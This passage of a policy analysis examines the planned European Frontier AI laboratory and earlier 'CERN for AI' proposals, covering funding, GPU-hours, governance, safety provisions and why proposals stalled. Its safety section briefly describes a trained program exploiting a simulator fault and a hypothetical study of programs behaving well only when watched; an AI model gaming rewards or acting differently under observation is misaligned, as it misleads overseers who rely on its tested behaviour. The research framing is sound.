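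The countries' contribution is less certain. The Élysée writes that they are planning to provide the GPU-hours, but *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, a report in the Polish newspaper Super Express, says they are still analysing the possibility. At €2 per GPU-hour, the price used earlier for the gigafactories, 500 million GPU-hours over five years would be worth €1 billion. The public share would then be larger than the private one, and the total would be about €1.8 billion. If the Élysée's figure of just over €1 billion already includes the computing, the implied price is about 40 cents per GPU-hour. Either the figure leaves out most of the public hours, or the founders expect them to be cheap.

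The Centre for Future Generations had warned that the cost of developing a frontier model was growing by a factor of 3.5 every year. At that rate, if a model costs €100 million when EFAI opens, its successor two years later would cost over €1.2 billion, more than the private commitment for all five years. The founders expect to announce more contributors when the laboratory starts work, and it would need many of them to keep up with rising costs.

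### About 11,400 processors

100 million GPU-hours equals about 11,400 GPUs running continuously for a year. That is about a ninth of the 100,000 chips that the European Commission first planned for each gigafactory, and about a seventh of what the Centre for Future Generations wanted to reserve for foundational research alone.

The comparison is rough because the founders have not specified which processors they mean, and a new chip can do as much computation in an hour as an old one does in several. Chips also sit idle some of the time. At 80% use, the countries would need about 14,300 of them to provide the promised hours. The private partners would provide additional computing time, but nobody has published an amount.

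For a research institute, 100 million GPU-hours is a lot, though it is much too little for a frontier laboratory. It would be enough for 1,000 experiments a year of 100,000 GPU-hours each, or for nearly 14 of the 30-day training runs described at the start. A team with a new idea about how machines learn could test it at a scale that few European universities can offer today.

How the countries deliver the hours could matter as much as the total. If the seven countries contribute equally, each provides about 14.3 million GPU-hours. If each one sets aside about 1,600 chips all year, no site has enough for a big experiment, and the 30-day run would take about six months. If a country with a large supercomputer instead lends 10,000 chips for a month at a time, it can host the run almost twice a year. Libnanews also points out the need to group enough processors together, and notes that the founders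 have not decided how to divide the hours between countries or which sites will provide them.

The countries intend to reserve computing time on public machines rather than build a data centre for every team. Other scientists already use the EuroHPC supercomputers. New machines are being added, but unless they arrive in time, EFAI's experiments could make climate scientists and biologists wait longer.

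### A consortium that owns a company

EFAI will have two legal bodies. The countries are preparing a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form under EU law that lets several member states run a digital project together. It will pool the countries' computing time with time allocated by the EU, and other states will be able to join. The Commission has promised to speed up approval.

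The consortium will own a non-profit European company that will run the laboratory. According to Libnanews, the company will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing between them. This should let it act more quickly than an organisation where seven governments discuss every experiment. The arrangement also avoids a new treaty, although each country still has to follow its own national procedures before taking part.

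The arrangement is a compromise between the plans discussed so far. The founders did not wait for all 27 EU members, which fits Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens's call for a coalition of willing states. But they chose EU law instead of a treaty, and they rely on companies for a large part of the resources. AMD's involvement is a little awkward for a laboratory that the Élysée presents as a step towards European sovereignty, since AMD has to obey American export rules.

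The founders have named an advisory committee, whose members serve in a personal capacity. They include ELLIS co-founder Bernhard Schölkopf, Menna El-Assady of ETH Zurich, the physicist Marylou Gabrié of the École normale supérieure in Paris, and Piotr Sankowski, who directs the IDEAS research institute in Poland. Entrepreneurs also sit on the committee, which will help choose the laboratory's leaders, its first research topics and the rules for allocating public computing time.

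That gives the committee considerable influence at the start, but its name suggests that others will make the final decisions. The founders have not announced how the countries will vote in the consortium, what AMD and Schwarz Digits can expect in return for their support, or who could overrule the laboratory's director. They plan to begin operations in the second quarter of 2027, about a year after the original launch date. Before then they have to set up both legal bodies, appoint the leaders and secure the computing power.

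### What the founders have said about safety

The Élysée's account of EFAI's purpose, funding and computing does not mention safety research, security rules or conditions for releasing a model. Libnanews and Super Express describe the governance and research topics in more detail but report nothing on safety either. None of the three uses the word "reliable", which was prominent in the 2025 announcement.

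This doesn't mean that the founders have decided against safety work, since they have published research directions rather than a programme, and the laboratory's future leaders will choose the first projects. Some of the topics the founders list could easily include safety. Models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation, and tools to speed up scientific research each raise their own safety problems.

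Suppose EFAI's researchers build a simulated warehouse and train a robot's control program inside it, rewarding the program whenever it loads a parcel within a minute. The simulation has a fault that lets parcels survive any impact, so the program learns to throw them. When the researchers try the program on a real robot, the parcels break. They correct the simulation, train the program again and publish the result. Any company that sold warehouse robots would do the same, because broken parcels would cost it money.

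A safety researcher at EFAI would instead ask whether a more capable program would learn to behave well only while somebody was watching. To find out, she builds 20 simulations with deliberate faults, puts a visible camera in half of them, and compares how often the program exploits the faults with and without the camera. She then looks inside the program for the pattern that distinguishes the two situations. No customer is waiting for her results, and the programs she trains are useless as products. If she needed as much computing as the interpretability project described earlier, 14 million GPU-hours a year, she would use about a seventh of EFAI's public supply.

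The plans so far would allow the laboratory's leaders to give a safety researcher computing time, but would not require them to. The advisory committee could change this fairly easily, since it will help write the rules for public computing time, and those rules could reserve a share for safety research before anyone has claims on the hours. Schölkopf at least knows the field, since the ELLIS institute in Tübingen has several research areas devoted to it.

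EFAI's commitment to open science creates another problem, because the founders want to study tools that speed up scientific discovery, and some of these could help poisoners, as the toxicity model described earlier could. Publishing the warehouse research would be harmless and useful to other laboratories. Libnanews reports that the founders have not settled the licences for results, models or weights. It mainly discusses how openness will fit with plans for start-ups, which may want to keep their best results to themselves. The licences will also determine whether the laboratory can withhold a dangerous model, and no public document assigns that decision to anyone.

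EFAI's modest size reduces the risk, because a laboratory with 11,400 processors is unlikely to train the world's most dangerous model by scaling up known methods. But its founders hope to discover better methods, and a breakthrough could make its model more capable than its computing power suggests. It would therefore be sensible to decide in advance who would test such a model and who could stop its release.

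### The Centre's five recommendations

The Centre for Future Generations welcomed the Frontier AI Initiative before its planned launch and made five recommendations. The most important for safety was to centre the mission on interpretability, robustness and human agency, so that users can understand and control a model and it keeps working under difficult conditions. The Centre gave scientists, armed forces and governments as examples of users who need this.

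EFAI has not publicly adopted such a mission. Its founders have described what they want to build, such as models of the physical world, whereas the Centre described the qualities a model should have. A laboratory could do both, but a project leader can report progress on a world model without showing that anyone understands it, which would count as a failure under the Centre's mission.

The founders have done more about sharing resources. The Centre wanted researchers to get computing, data or money based on how promising their projects were, and suggested mixed-nationality teams to prevent disputes over each country's share. A consortium that pools computing time is a good start, but it will work less well if each country expects its own researchers to receive the hours it contributed.

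The Centre thought the laboratory should do research "best done in-house", including work that attackers could misuse, and expected spies and thieves to be interested in the results. EFAI might use computers in seven countries, plus those of private partners, and share most of its findings openly. This suits a research institute but would be poor for sensitive work, unless the founders add a secure site with stricter rules.

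The Centre also wanted leaders with technical credibility and political skill, and offered Matt Clifford's role in founding the UK's AI Safety Institute as a partial model. It advised against governing by consensus, which the separate company could help avoid. EFAI had no director when it was launched, so it is too early to judge whether it will follow either recommendation.

The Centre hoped that non-profit status would protect the laboratory from the commercial and geopolitical pressure to "release or perish". EFAI has some protection from commercial pressure because it will not depend on selling a model next year, but geopolitical pressure had increased by the time of the launch.

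### How American restrictions changed the argument

When France, Germany and the Commission announced the Frontier AI Initiative in 2025, the risk of losing access to American models was mostly hypothetical. The Centre for Future Generations mentioned possible service restrictions alongside data theft and unfavourable terms of trade. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

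European campaigners immediately cited the directive to support their case. In *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026), the European AI Forum called it a reckoning for years of hesitation, demanded a summit on AI sovereignty, and complained that Europe "relies on US providers and hopes it will be fine". The Forum had been making the same case for years, and the directive gave it new evidence.

By December, senior European politicians were making the argument. According to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026), Ursula von der Leyen said at the Paris summit that the United States and China had restricted access to leading technologies over the past year, and that Europe should invest where dependence was most dangerous. She did not mention Anthropic in these remarks, which could also refer to chips and other products. Emmanuel Macron said that Europeans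 had no choice but to speed up. Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy minister for digital affairs, told Super Express that the next AI breakthroughs had to be made in Europe as well as used there.

The restrictions made a European laboratory easier to justify to voters and finance ministers, who can understand the danger of a foreign government switching off a service even if they may not care much about world models. The restrictions probably also helped to widen the project from two countries to seven, though the founders have not given this as a reason. Concern about access predated June, since the Expert Forum had met in April.

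EFAI is a weak answer to the problem, however. A company in Milan that lost access to Fable 5 would need another model of similar quality within days, and EFAI will not open until spring 2027. Even then, it plans to work on technology beyond today's language models, with a small fraction of the computing power that American companies have. Mistral is closer to offering a replacement. At the same summit, it agreed with ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, to develop European computing capacity for advanced models.

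The new argument also adds to the pressure to catch up, because every delay now looks like continued dependence. Macron told the summit that Europe could win the race and wanted to. Politicians could also have taken the long wait for Mythos as a reason to build up European expertise in testing, with researchers whom American companies and the US government might trust with early access.

Two days before EFAI's launch, an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). If the laboratory opens on schedule, four to seven of those months will already have passed.

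## How the designs compare on safety, and whether a European laboratory would reduce risk

EFAI's founders have until the spring of 2027 to write most of their laboratory's rules. They could borrow from eight years of earlier proposals, although few of the people behind those proposals worked out what safety would mean in practice. The nine main designs compare as follows, with "not stated" where the designers left a point open:

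| Design | Meaning given to safety | Unit responsible | Reserved share of money or computing | Security and release rules | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIRE | Value alignment and measurable limits (2018); the EU's seven criteria and robots that do not hurt people (2023) | Informal advisory group on ethical, legal and social issues (2018); not stated (2023) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
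| ELLIS | Not stated in 2018; later robustness, privacy, human oversight and some alignment research | None; individual researchers and grant-funded projects | None | Researchers may publish all results | Not stated |
| EDIRAS | Reproducible results and responsible use of AI in science | Training and standards unit; separate EU body to monitor AI in research | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
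| CEPS | The EU's seven requirements, with guidance for each use | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Centre for Future Generations | Interpretable, reliable models with provable limits; controls on dangerous abilities | Scaling and Deployment Board with the Director of Security | At least 25% of computing and staff spending for foundational research, which is broader than safety | Two security tiers; open, licensed or withheld weights, depending on danger | Probably the Executive Director; expert boards only advise |
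| LAION | Countermeasures to serious harms, with open models for outsiders to study | Safety laboratories with graded security | Own computing, amount not stated | Open models, data and findings; isolated tests of the riskiest systems | Not stated |
| AI Safety Project | Tests for dangerous abilities, more reliable training, protection of models in use | The whole institution | Everything | Restricted membership, divided information, internal review | Not stated |
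| Parisi manifesto (Democratic Party version) | Safety and ethics "at the centre", undefined | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| EFAI | Not stated; the 2025 announcement promised "more reliable" models | Not stated | Not stated | Open science; licences undecided | Not stated |

CLAIRE in 2023, CEPS and Italy's Democratic Party all treated safety as a quality that AI would have if Europeans built it carefully. The science advisers behind EDIRAS took a similar view of good research. LAION and the Centre for Future Generations gave safety-related work its own programme, and ELLIS added one later through the ELSA grant. Only Ho and colleagues, in their proposal for an AI Safety Project, made safety the purpose of the whole institution.

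The choice of design affects how easily an outsider could notice that a laboratory was neglecting safety. If safety has its own programme, a minister can look up how much money and how many GPU-hours it used. When safety is treated as a quality of the product, she has to wait for the product and then find somebody who can test it. The staff of a laboratory that works only on safety have no product of their own to rush, but they depend on other people's models.

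Hardly any of the proposals specify who could stop the work. Even the entry for the Centre is inferred from who can dismiss whom. Differences in time and length explain some of the gaps, since Petropoulos and colleagues spent five months on their blueprint, whereas CLAIRE and euRobotics made their case in two pages. But lack of space isn't the whole explanation, because those two pages include the cost of the Apollo programme.

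Petropoulos and colleagues also proposed protecting whistleblowers, publishing safety assessments, and disclosing what the laboratory's models can do, even during training. These safeguards don't require a formal power to stop a run. In the earlier example of a model that proved good at hacking three weeks into a 30-day run, a worried employee could go public. The embarrassment might lead management to pause the run, but perhaps not before it finished nine days later.

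EFAI's gaps matter most because it is the only one of the newer designs that has partners and funding. They are also the easiest to fill because EFAI is not yet training a model.

### What a fixed share would buy

If, for illustration, the Centre reserved 10% or 30% of its average annual budget of €10.5 billion for safety research, that would be €1.05 billion or €3.15 billion a year. For EFAI, the clearest figures are the private partners' €160 million a year, which is only partly cash according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, and the public GPU-hours that the countries may add. The same shares of the private contribution alone would be €16 million or €48 million a year.

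| Illustration | Centre for Future Generations | EFAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average money per year | €10.5 billion | €160 million |
| 10% for safety | €1.05 billion | €16 million |
| 30% for safety | €3.15 billion | €48 million |
| Computing per year | 2.8 billion GPU-hours | 100 million GPU-hours |
| 10% for safety | 280 million GPU-hours | 10 million GPU-hours |
| 30% for safety | 840 million GPU-hours | 30 million GPU-hours |

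The Centre's computing figure assumes that its chips are busy 80% of the time. Its budget already covers the chips, while EFAI's public GPU-hours would come on top of the private money.

A tenth of the Centre's yearly budget is more than EFAI's private partners have promised for all five years. A tenth of EFAI's resources would still be useful. If the €16 million were all cash, it would pay for 32 people at the Centre's assumed cost of €500,000 each. With 10 million GPU-hours, they could repeat the hacking test on 100 practice networks 125 times a year.

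With 10% of EFAI's computing power, safety researchers could not run the interpretability project described earlier, which needed 14 million GPU-hours a year. With 30%, they could run two projects of that size. So a 10% share would probably be enough for a serious testing team, but a team that also trains its own models to study would need closer to 30%.

### Work that companies neglect

Supporters of a public laboratory expect it to take on research that companies avoid. Juijn and colleagues wanted several different research programmes because companies that copy one another are likely to share weaknesses.

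If ten research programmes each have a 10% chance of success and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If all ten are versions of one idea and succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 10%. If the leadership of a single laboratory chose all ten, the chance would be somewhere in between.

There is some evidence that companies neglect safety, but it is limited. OpenAI broke a promise to its Superalignment team and later disbanded it. Juijn and colleagues also noted that companies increasingly published their safety reports well after releasing the models. These examples date from 2023 and 2024 and concern a handful of companies. But another company, Anthropic, did the interpretability research that Juijn and colleagues held up as an example for Europe.

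Companies evidently pay for some safety research, particularly when it might improve their products. The funding gap is probably larger for work with no commercial use. European grants have paid for such work through TAILOR and ELSA, which partly supports the claim that public money would fill the gap. But neither project had to compete for chips with frontier model training at the same laboratory.

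### A European voice and independent experts

Juijn and colleagues also thought that Europe could not shape AI through regulation alone. Drafting of the AI Act began in 2020, and when they wrote, some of its requirements were not due until 2027. A foreign company could stay out of the European market, and criminals could still use its model to attack European targets. They wrote that building advanced AI would give the EU "a hand on the steering wheel".

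It is less clear how the laboratory would turn a good model into influence. One proposed route is a "race to the top", in which a European laboratory publishes more about its models than the law requires and its competitors have to do the same. For example, a hospital choosing between two models might prefer the one with published test results, which would lead the other supplier to publish its own. This could work if the models were about equally good. But a hospital is unlikely to accept much worse diagnoses in return for better documentation, so the argument depends on the laboratory first catching up with its competitors.

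The British experience with Mythos suggests that Europe could also gain some influence through expertise in testing, without building a frontier laboratory. The UK's AI Security Institute had that expertise but no frontier model of its own, and it got access to Mythos well before the EU did. This is only one case, though, and Britain's close alliance with the United States may also have helped.

The same goes for training independent experts, where the proposals' best example is again a testing institute. Petropoulos and colleagues wrote that the EU's AI Office had struggled to attract well-known leaders and technical staff, while the British institute had quickly overcome bureaucratic obstacles. Juijn and colleagues credited part of the British institute's success to prominent hires such as the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving.

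Supporters reasonably argued that a larger public laboratory with plenty of chips could keep some researchers in public service. Many academics had joined companies to try their ideas with more computing power than a university could offer. Visiting researchers would also take what they learned at the laboratory back to their own countries. Regulators could then call on more people who understand frontier models and don't work for the companies that sell them. This seems the strongest of the supporters' three claims, although it depends more on chips and good salaries than on building a European rival to ChatGPT.

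### Another model builder

Critics expect a European laboratory to put building its model ahead of safety work. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, the LessWrong post, describes a "catch-up lab" of this kind as the realistic outcome. The post would support a version in which the leading companies paused and merged their work into one project, but says their chief executives probably wouldn't agree and even Mistral would resist joining. Brundage proposes gradual pooling to get round that problem.

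Elliot Jones, who had examined a shared safety laboratory for Chatham House, made a related criticism after von der Leyen's Paris speech. In Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025), he said that CERN's founders had wanted international collaboration and scientific understanding, rather than just "bigger and bigger facilities". He wanted a CERN for AI to lead on responsible uses that benefit citizens, and he opposed a race to train ever-larger models "in the name of 'sovereignty'". CERN has built bigger and bigger accelerators, but to answer questions in physics, and Jones worried that an AI laboratory would treat size as the goal.

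This prediction looks about half right so far. EUROPA, the consortium that won the Commission's frontier competition, fits it well because the brief specified a very large model and included no money for safety research. EFAI fits it less well because its founders want to study world models and new learning methods, and have not promised a competitor to the leading chatbots. They have not promised any safety research either, so EFAI could avoid the catch-up race and still do little to reduce risk.

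The critics have better evidence that a European laboratory would stay behind. Juijn and colleagues reported in 2024 that the best European general-purpose model ranked 11th on a leaderboard based on users' ratings. The gap in computing power is more important evidence, and it has grown since then. A commenter on the LessWrong post, writing with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, puts a new European laboratory two to three generations behind, but gives no calculation. The Centre usually cites DeepSeek in response, but one success by a private Chinese company is weak evidence for a forecast about a new public institution in Europe.

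### Whether it would speed up the race

At least where competition between models is concerned, the critics are unlikely to be right both that a European laboratory would lag behind and that it would intensify the race. A laboratory that stayed two generations behind would put very little pressure on the leaders to hurry. It would become one more developer with a reason to cut its tests short if it caught up, but then it would no longer be lagging.

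A laboratory that trailed the leading companies could still do harm in other ways. If it published its model weights, it could spread abilities that those companies had kept behind safeguards. Politicians elsewhere could also cite the laboratory as a reason to spend more and regulate less. Juijn and colleagues described how American policymakers gave their companies more freedom because they saw themselves in a race with China. A modest European laboratory would probably have a much smaller effect, though speeches about winning could increase it.

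The Centre, like Reddel and Pataki, replies that a public or non-profit laboratory avoids the worst of this competition, though the mandate to catch up weakens that claim. Juijn and colleagues were more candid about the danger, warning that some partner companies might try to sacrifice trustworthiness for speed. They asked the laboratory's leaders to set guardrails but didn't specify any.

Neither side has measured how a public laboratory would affect a race between AI companies, and there is no close precedent, so the argument rests on incentives. These suggest that a laboratory that tests models and studies their faults should lower the risk somewhat, while one with a mandate to catch up could raise it. EFAI currently has no duty to test models and lacks the resources to catch up, so its direct effect on the race is likely to be small for several years.

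### A laboratory or an inspection agency

The LessWrong post instead recommends an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA issues nuclear safety standards, which countries adopt in their own laws, and supports reviews and inspections. The post's writer, who helped draft an appeal called the Global Call for AI Red Lines, wants governments to agree on binding limits now and then create the new institution. The writer argues that states will respect limits only if they can trust an independent body to check that others do too.

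Several precedents in the post follow this order. The EU passed the AI Act before all the technical thresholds existed, then set up the AI Office. Governments agreed on general aims for protecting the ozone layer before they strengthened the detailed controls. The nuclear example fits less well, because the IAEA began in 1957, eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. An institution can evidently come before the strictest rules and help make them workable.

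A treaty's effectiveness would also depend on the inspection agency's test methods and its access to models. If a treaty banned any model that could break into more than 40 of the 100 practice networks, inspectors with ordinary access would pass the model in the earlier example, which would score 12, while inspectors with deeper access would fail it because it would score 55.

Deep access is also risky, because an inspector who can copy the weights can leak them. Brundage says a key problem, as in arms control, is letting sceptical outsiders verify a system's safety without making the system less secure. A public laboratory would be a sensible place to invent methods for this, but they would be of limited use if nobody had the right to apply them to a company's model.

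The post offers no evidence that campaigning for a laboratory takes support away from a treaty. It acknowledges that readers may reach other conclusions if they don't share its premises, one of which is that enforcement and political will are scarcer than research. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, apparently saw uses for both kinds of institution, since he has called at different times for a "CERN for AGI" to coordinate safety research and for an equivalent of the IAEA. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks.)

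Inspections have some political support. Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI have called for a body modelled on the IAEA, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for enforced limits. China's premier, Li Qiang, has spoken of a red line that AI development must not cross. But none of these statements commits a government to let foreign inspectors into a data centre.

The laboratory's main practical advantage is that seven European countries could found EFAI without the agreement of the United States or China, while an inspection agency without those two countries would miss most of the models it was meant to inspect. If the risk comes mainly from those models, though, the laboratory would reduce it less than an agency that could inspect them. The AI Office is the closest thing Europe has to an inspector, and the office and a well-equipped laboratory working together would probably reduce risk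 more than either could alone.

### Pacing the frontier and building towards it

Von der Leyen has moved some way towards the critics' position. In February 2025 she said that the AI race was "far from being over" and that global leadership was "still up for grabs", according to Science|Business. In her annual State of the Union address in September 2026, she called for pacing the development of frontier models because of their potential for disruption. She also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

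Eleven weeks later she attended the Paris summit that launched EFAI, where Macron said that Europeans had to speed up and she called for investment to reduce dependence. HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA* adds that the Commission is preparing a technological sovereignty fund that could buy stakes in AI companies.

Pacing frontier development is compatible with building European AI, up to a point. EFAI is far too small to train the models that worry von der Leyen most, so it could expand considerably without reaching the frontier. One could also argue that the leaders should slow down while Europe catches up, but this would benefit Europe, so the American and Chinese governments would have good reason to suspect its motives.

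The call to slow down would be more credible if European laboratories accepted the same limits. EFAI's founders could agree to halt a training run after a certain test result, and give someone outside the management the power to enforce this. The agreement would hardly restrict them today because they are so far from the frontier. It would restrict them, and matter for safety, only if they succeeded.

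Von der Leyen's promise of cooperation could help here. Petropoulos and colleagues wanted Britain and Canada as founding members of their laboratory, partly because both had well-resourced AI safety institutes. Neither is one of EFAI's seven countries, but EFAI could still develop safety tests with the two institutes and try them on its own models first. European officials could then ask American companies to run the same tests, which is a more specific request than asking them to slow down.

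## Why no proposal was adopted in full

EFAI resembles several earlier designs but follows none of them. Similarly, for most proposals since 2018, governments, the Commission and private donors have carried out something like one part of the plan and left out the rest, often including the part its supporters cared about most.

### What survived from each proposal

| Proposal | Closest result so far | Who provided it | Still missing |
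|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIRE's 2018 hub | The TAILOR research network and the Adra partnership | EU and industry | A central hub with "Google-scale" computing |
| The 2023 moonshot | EUROPA's planned open model | Commission and EuroHPC | The €100 billion and the hub |
| ELLIS | Fellowships, a doctoral programme and two institutes | Universities, Baden-Württemberg, Finland, foundations and EU grants | An intergovernmental organisation and shared computing |
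| EDIRAS | RAISE | Commission, companies and foundations | An institute with its own sites |
| CEPS plan | The Apply AI Strategy | Commission | Central management and €100–120 billion |
| Centre for Future Generations' blueprint | EFAI | Seven countries, AMD and Schwarz Digits | Frontier-scale computing, the reserved quarter for foundational research and the expert boards |
| LAION's petition | Gigafactories, still at the bidding stage | Companies, with public customers | Public ownership and safety laboratories |
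| AI Safety Project | The UK's AI Security Institute | British government | A joint laboratory of several countries |
| Parisi manifesto | None | Nobody | The whole centre |

These resemblances are weak evidence that the proposals influenced policy. LAION asked for 100,000 chips in 2023, and the Commission announced the same number for each gigafactory two years later, but by then companies were already building clusters of that size. Von der Leyen clearly borrowed the CERN comparison, and the Commission asked for the advice that led to EDIRAS, but in most other cases officials could have reached the same idea independently.

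The parts of the proposals that were adopted mostly relied on existing universities, budgets or legal forms, while the rest would generally have required several governments to commit to one institution for a long time. Governments seldom publish their reasons for ignoring a proposal, so the explanations below draw on both documents and inference.

### No agreed purpose

A government that wanted a CERN for AI would first have to decide which kind. A reply written with Claude's help and posted under *A CERN for AI is a distraction* cites a count by the Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank. The institute found 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that had used the label, for purposes as different as testing models and making Europe competitive in computing.

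A 2025 RAND paper reviews CERN's history, sets out five concepts of a CERN for AI, and proposes judging them with Porter's five forces. Michael Porter, a business scholar, devised this method to explain why some industries are more profitable than others. It considers rivalry between existing firms, the threat of new ones, the threat of substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and of customers. RAND uses it to estimate how valuable each concept might be and what would make it hard to coordinate and carry out.

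Two of the designs described earlier illustrate the method. A European frontier laboratory would face intense rivalry from American companies, and its customers could switch to another model. It would also depend on a powerful supplier, since chips account for 41% of the Centre for Future Generations' proposed budget. A safety laboratory would have fewer rivals, and governments would have few substitutes for its independent tests. Its weakness would be its suppliers, the AI companies, which could refuse to lend it their models, as the EU found with Mythos.

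On this reading, the safety laboratory looks more valuable, provided it can get access to models. But Porter designed his method for firms that want to keep their profits. A public laboratory may do what governments founded it to do by giving away a good safety test, even though it earns nothing from the test. The method is therefore more useful for finding practical obstacles than for measuring public benefit.

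Brundage concluded that the biggest obstacle to support was the lack of a detailed plan that suited the incentives of companies and countries, which left the idea at a low "policy readiness level". He had earlier told a student at Berkeley that the idea was controversial because it could go against some parties' interests, but he later called this the wrong answer.

This explanation fits the two-page case for the moonshot better than it fits the Centre's blueprint, which governments also didn't adopt even though it has a budget, a legal form and a management structure. More detail was evidently not enough, and Brundage's first answer may have been closer to the truth in Europe. Disagreement over purpose can't explain everything either, because a government could have picked one design and ignored the others. But the disagreement did make the "CERN for AI" label easy to reuse, and von der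 Leyen could apply it to a research council and then to data centres without clearly breaking a promise.

### Budgets fixed for seven years

The EU sets its spending limits for seven years at a time. All member states must agree on them, and the European Parliament must consent. CLAIRE and euRobotics wanted their moonshot to begin in 2024, but governments had long since divided the money for the current period, which runs from 2021 to 2027.

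The sums were also very large by EU standards. The Centre for Future Generations' *EU needs a CERN moment* equates the €30–35 billion for its laboratory with a third of Horizon Europe's seven-year budget. On that basis, Horizon Europe has about €13.5 billion a year. The laboratory's average of €10.5 billion a year would have been more than three-quarters of that, and the moonshot's €16.7 billion would have exceeded it.

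The Commission worked within these limits in its gigafactory plan. According to The Decoder's *Europe's €200 billion AI bet signals a new era*, the plan drew money from several existing EU programmes, including Horizon Europe, and from the cohesion funds, which mainly support poorer regions. This avoided waiting for a new budget, but the plan had to compete with other projects for the money.

Budget limits are a well-documented obstacle to large plans, but they explain much less about why small ones were not adopted in full. Six ELLIS laboratories would eventually have cost €180 million a year, little more than 1% of Horizon Europe's annual average. CLAIRE and ELLIS also launched at a good time, in 2018, while the EU was still preparing its 2021–2027 budget, but they got networks instead of the institutions they had asked for.

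Governments can go beyond the normal EU budget in what they consider an emergency. In 2020 they agreed to let the EU borrow up to €750 billion for recovery from the pandemic. No comparable agreement followed ChatGPT's release or the American restrictions of June 2026. The seven-year budget made it difficult to fund a large laboratory quickly, but the lack of any special arrangement suggests that governments did not consider a laboratory urgent enough to justify one.

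### Leicht's scale objection

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) responds to the American government's order on Fable 5 with a harsher argument about money, that even the largest European plans were too small. He assumes that the best models give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and that other countries cannot rely on the United States to share them. If both assumptions hold, these countries need their own frontier model, and he thinks they should build it with methods already known to work.

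Leicht argues that no single middle power (a country less powerful than the United States or China) could do this, because its capital markets are too shallow for private investors to cover the cost and its government could not pay alone. A coalition would also have to withstand American pressure, which might extend to trade and military cooperation. He suggests starting with the EU, Canada and Australia, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join.

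Even a committed member might leave if, for example, the United States offered it new data centres and an exemption from export controls. Leicht therefore wants the members to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance.

He puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years, according to a podcast summary by Reed, and expects it to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. The initial estimate averages $125 billion a year, about ten times the average annual cost of the Centre for Future Generations' proposed laboratory. By EFAI's launch, roughly six months after the essay, the estimate would have reached $600 billion.

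Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* supports Leicht's view of the gap. It cites an estimate that private AI investment in the United States approached $286 billion in 2025, and accepts that no coalition of middle powers could match American spending. But it argues that scattered national projects worth a few billion would change little, and recommends concentrating on critical and regulated uses, where reliability and control matter more than price. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) likewise describes reliable AI as an unmet need that a partnership of middle powers could serve.

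Leicht dismisses the EU's own efforts as "massively underfunded subsidies for blue-skies research". He admits that readers may take his essay either as a plan or as proof that the plan could never work. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises the essay but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing. The concern is fair because a threshold of $500 billion makes every realistic European budget look equally useless.

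The scale objection applies only to a frontier laboratory. The earlier hacking test needs only modest computing power, however much Microsoft spends, and a research institute can discover a new method without training the largest model. Leicht also wrote after governments had passed over most of the proposals, which weakens the objection as an explanation for their decisions. Some European advisers had made a milder version of the objection earlier, when SAPEA warned in 2024 against competing with the big technology companies.

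### Access to foreign models instead

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) shows how this reasoning can lead away from a shared laboratory. A group of experts wrote it between May and September 2026, without funding from companies, governments or EU institutions. They consider guaranteed access to frontier AI crucial and say Europe could either secure access to foreign models or develop its own. The strategy covers both options but concentrates on foreign models because of "the extremely high costs of a successful European frontier AI project".

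A pooled frontier laboratory would belong to the second route, so it is not the experts' main answer. But they do want to raise Europe's share of the world's AI data centre capacity from about 5% to 15% by 2030, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*. If the world total doubled in that time, Europe would need six times its present capacity. They also want a group of willing member states to use Europe's strong positions in the supply chain, such as ASML's chip-making machines, as leverage.

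Margrethe Vestager, one of the strategy's backers, was among the commissioners who received the EDIRAS recommendation in 2024. Stanciuc reports that she now thinks Europe's governments are not taking AI seriously. Her criticism is useful because she served in the Commission for a decade, although she blames governments and not her former colleagues.

The strategy gives a clear reason for preferring access, but independent experts wrote it, so it cannot show why governments made the same choice. The terms of access would matter a great deal for safety research. A model that answers questions is enough for a European hospital, but a safety team needs deeper access, as the earlier hacking test showed.

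### Three legal routes

Most of the more detailed plans considered a treaty, a joint undertaking or, in EFAI's case, an EDIC.

| | Treaty organisation | Joint undertaking | EDIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to approve it | Each founding state, usually including its parliament | EU ministers in the Council | At least three member states and the Commission |
| Example | CERN | EuroHPC | The consortium that will own EFAI's laboratory |
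| Time needed | Nearly five years from the first proposal | Ten months from proposal to operation | EFAI hopes to open four to seven months after its launch |
| Independence | Own treaty and member contributions | EU regulation, which the Council can amend | Own members and statutes, within EU rules |

To make a treaty, governments first agree to negotiate. Their delegates draft a text that settles the location of the headquarters, the voting rules and each country's contribution. Ministers sign it, and each country then ratifies it under its own constitution. The treaty takes effect once enough countries have ratified it.

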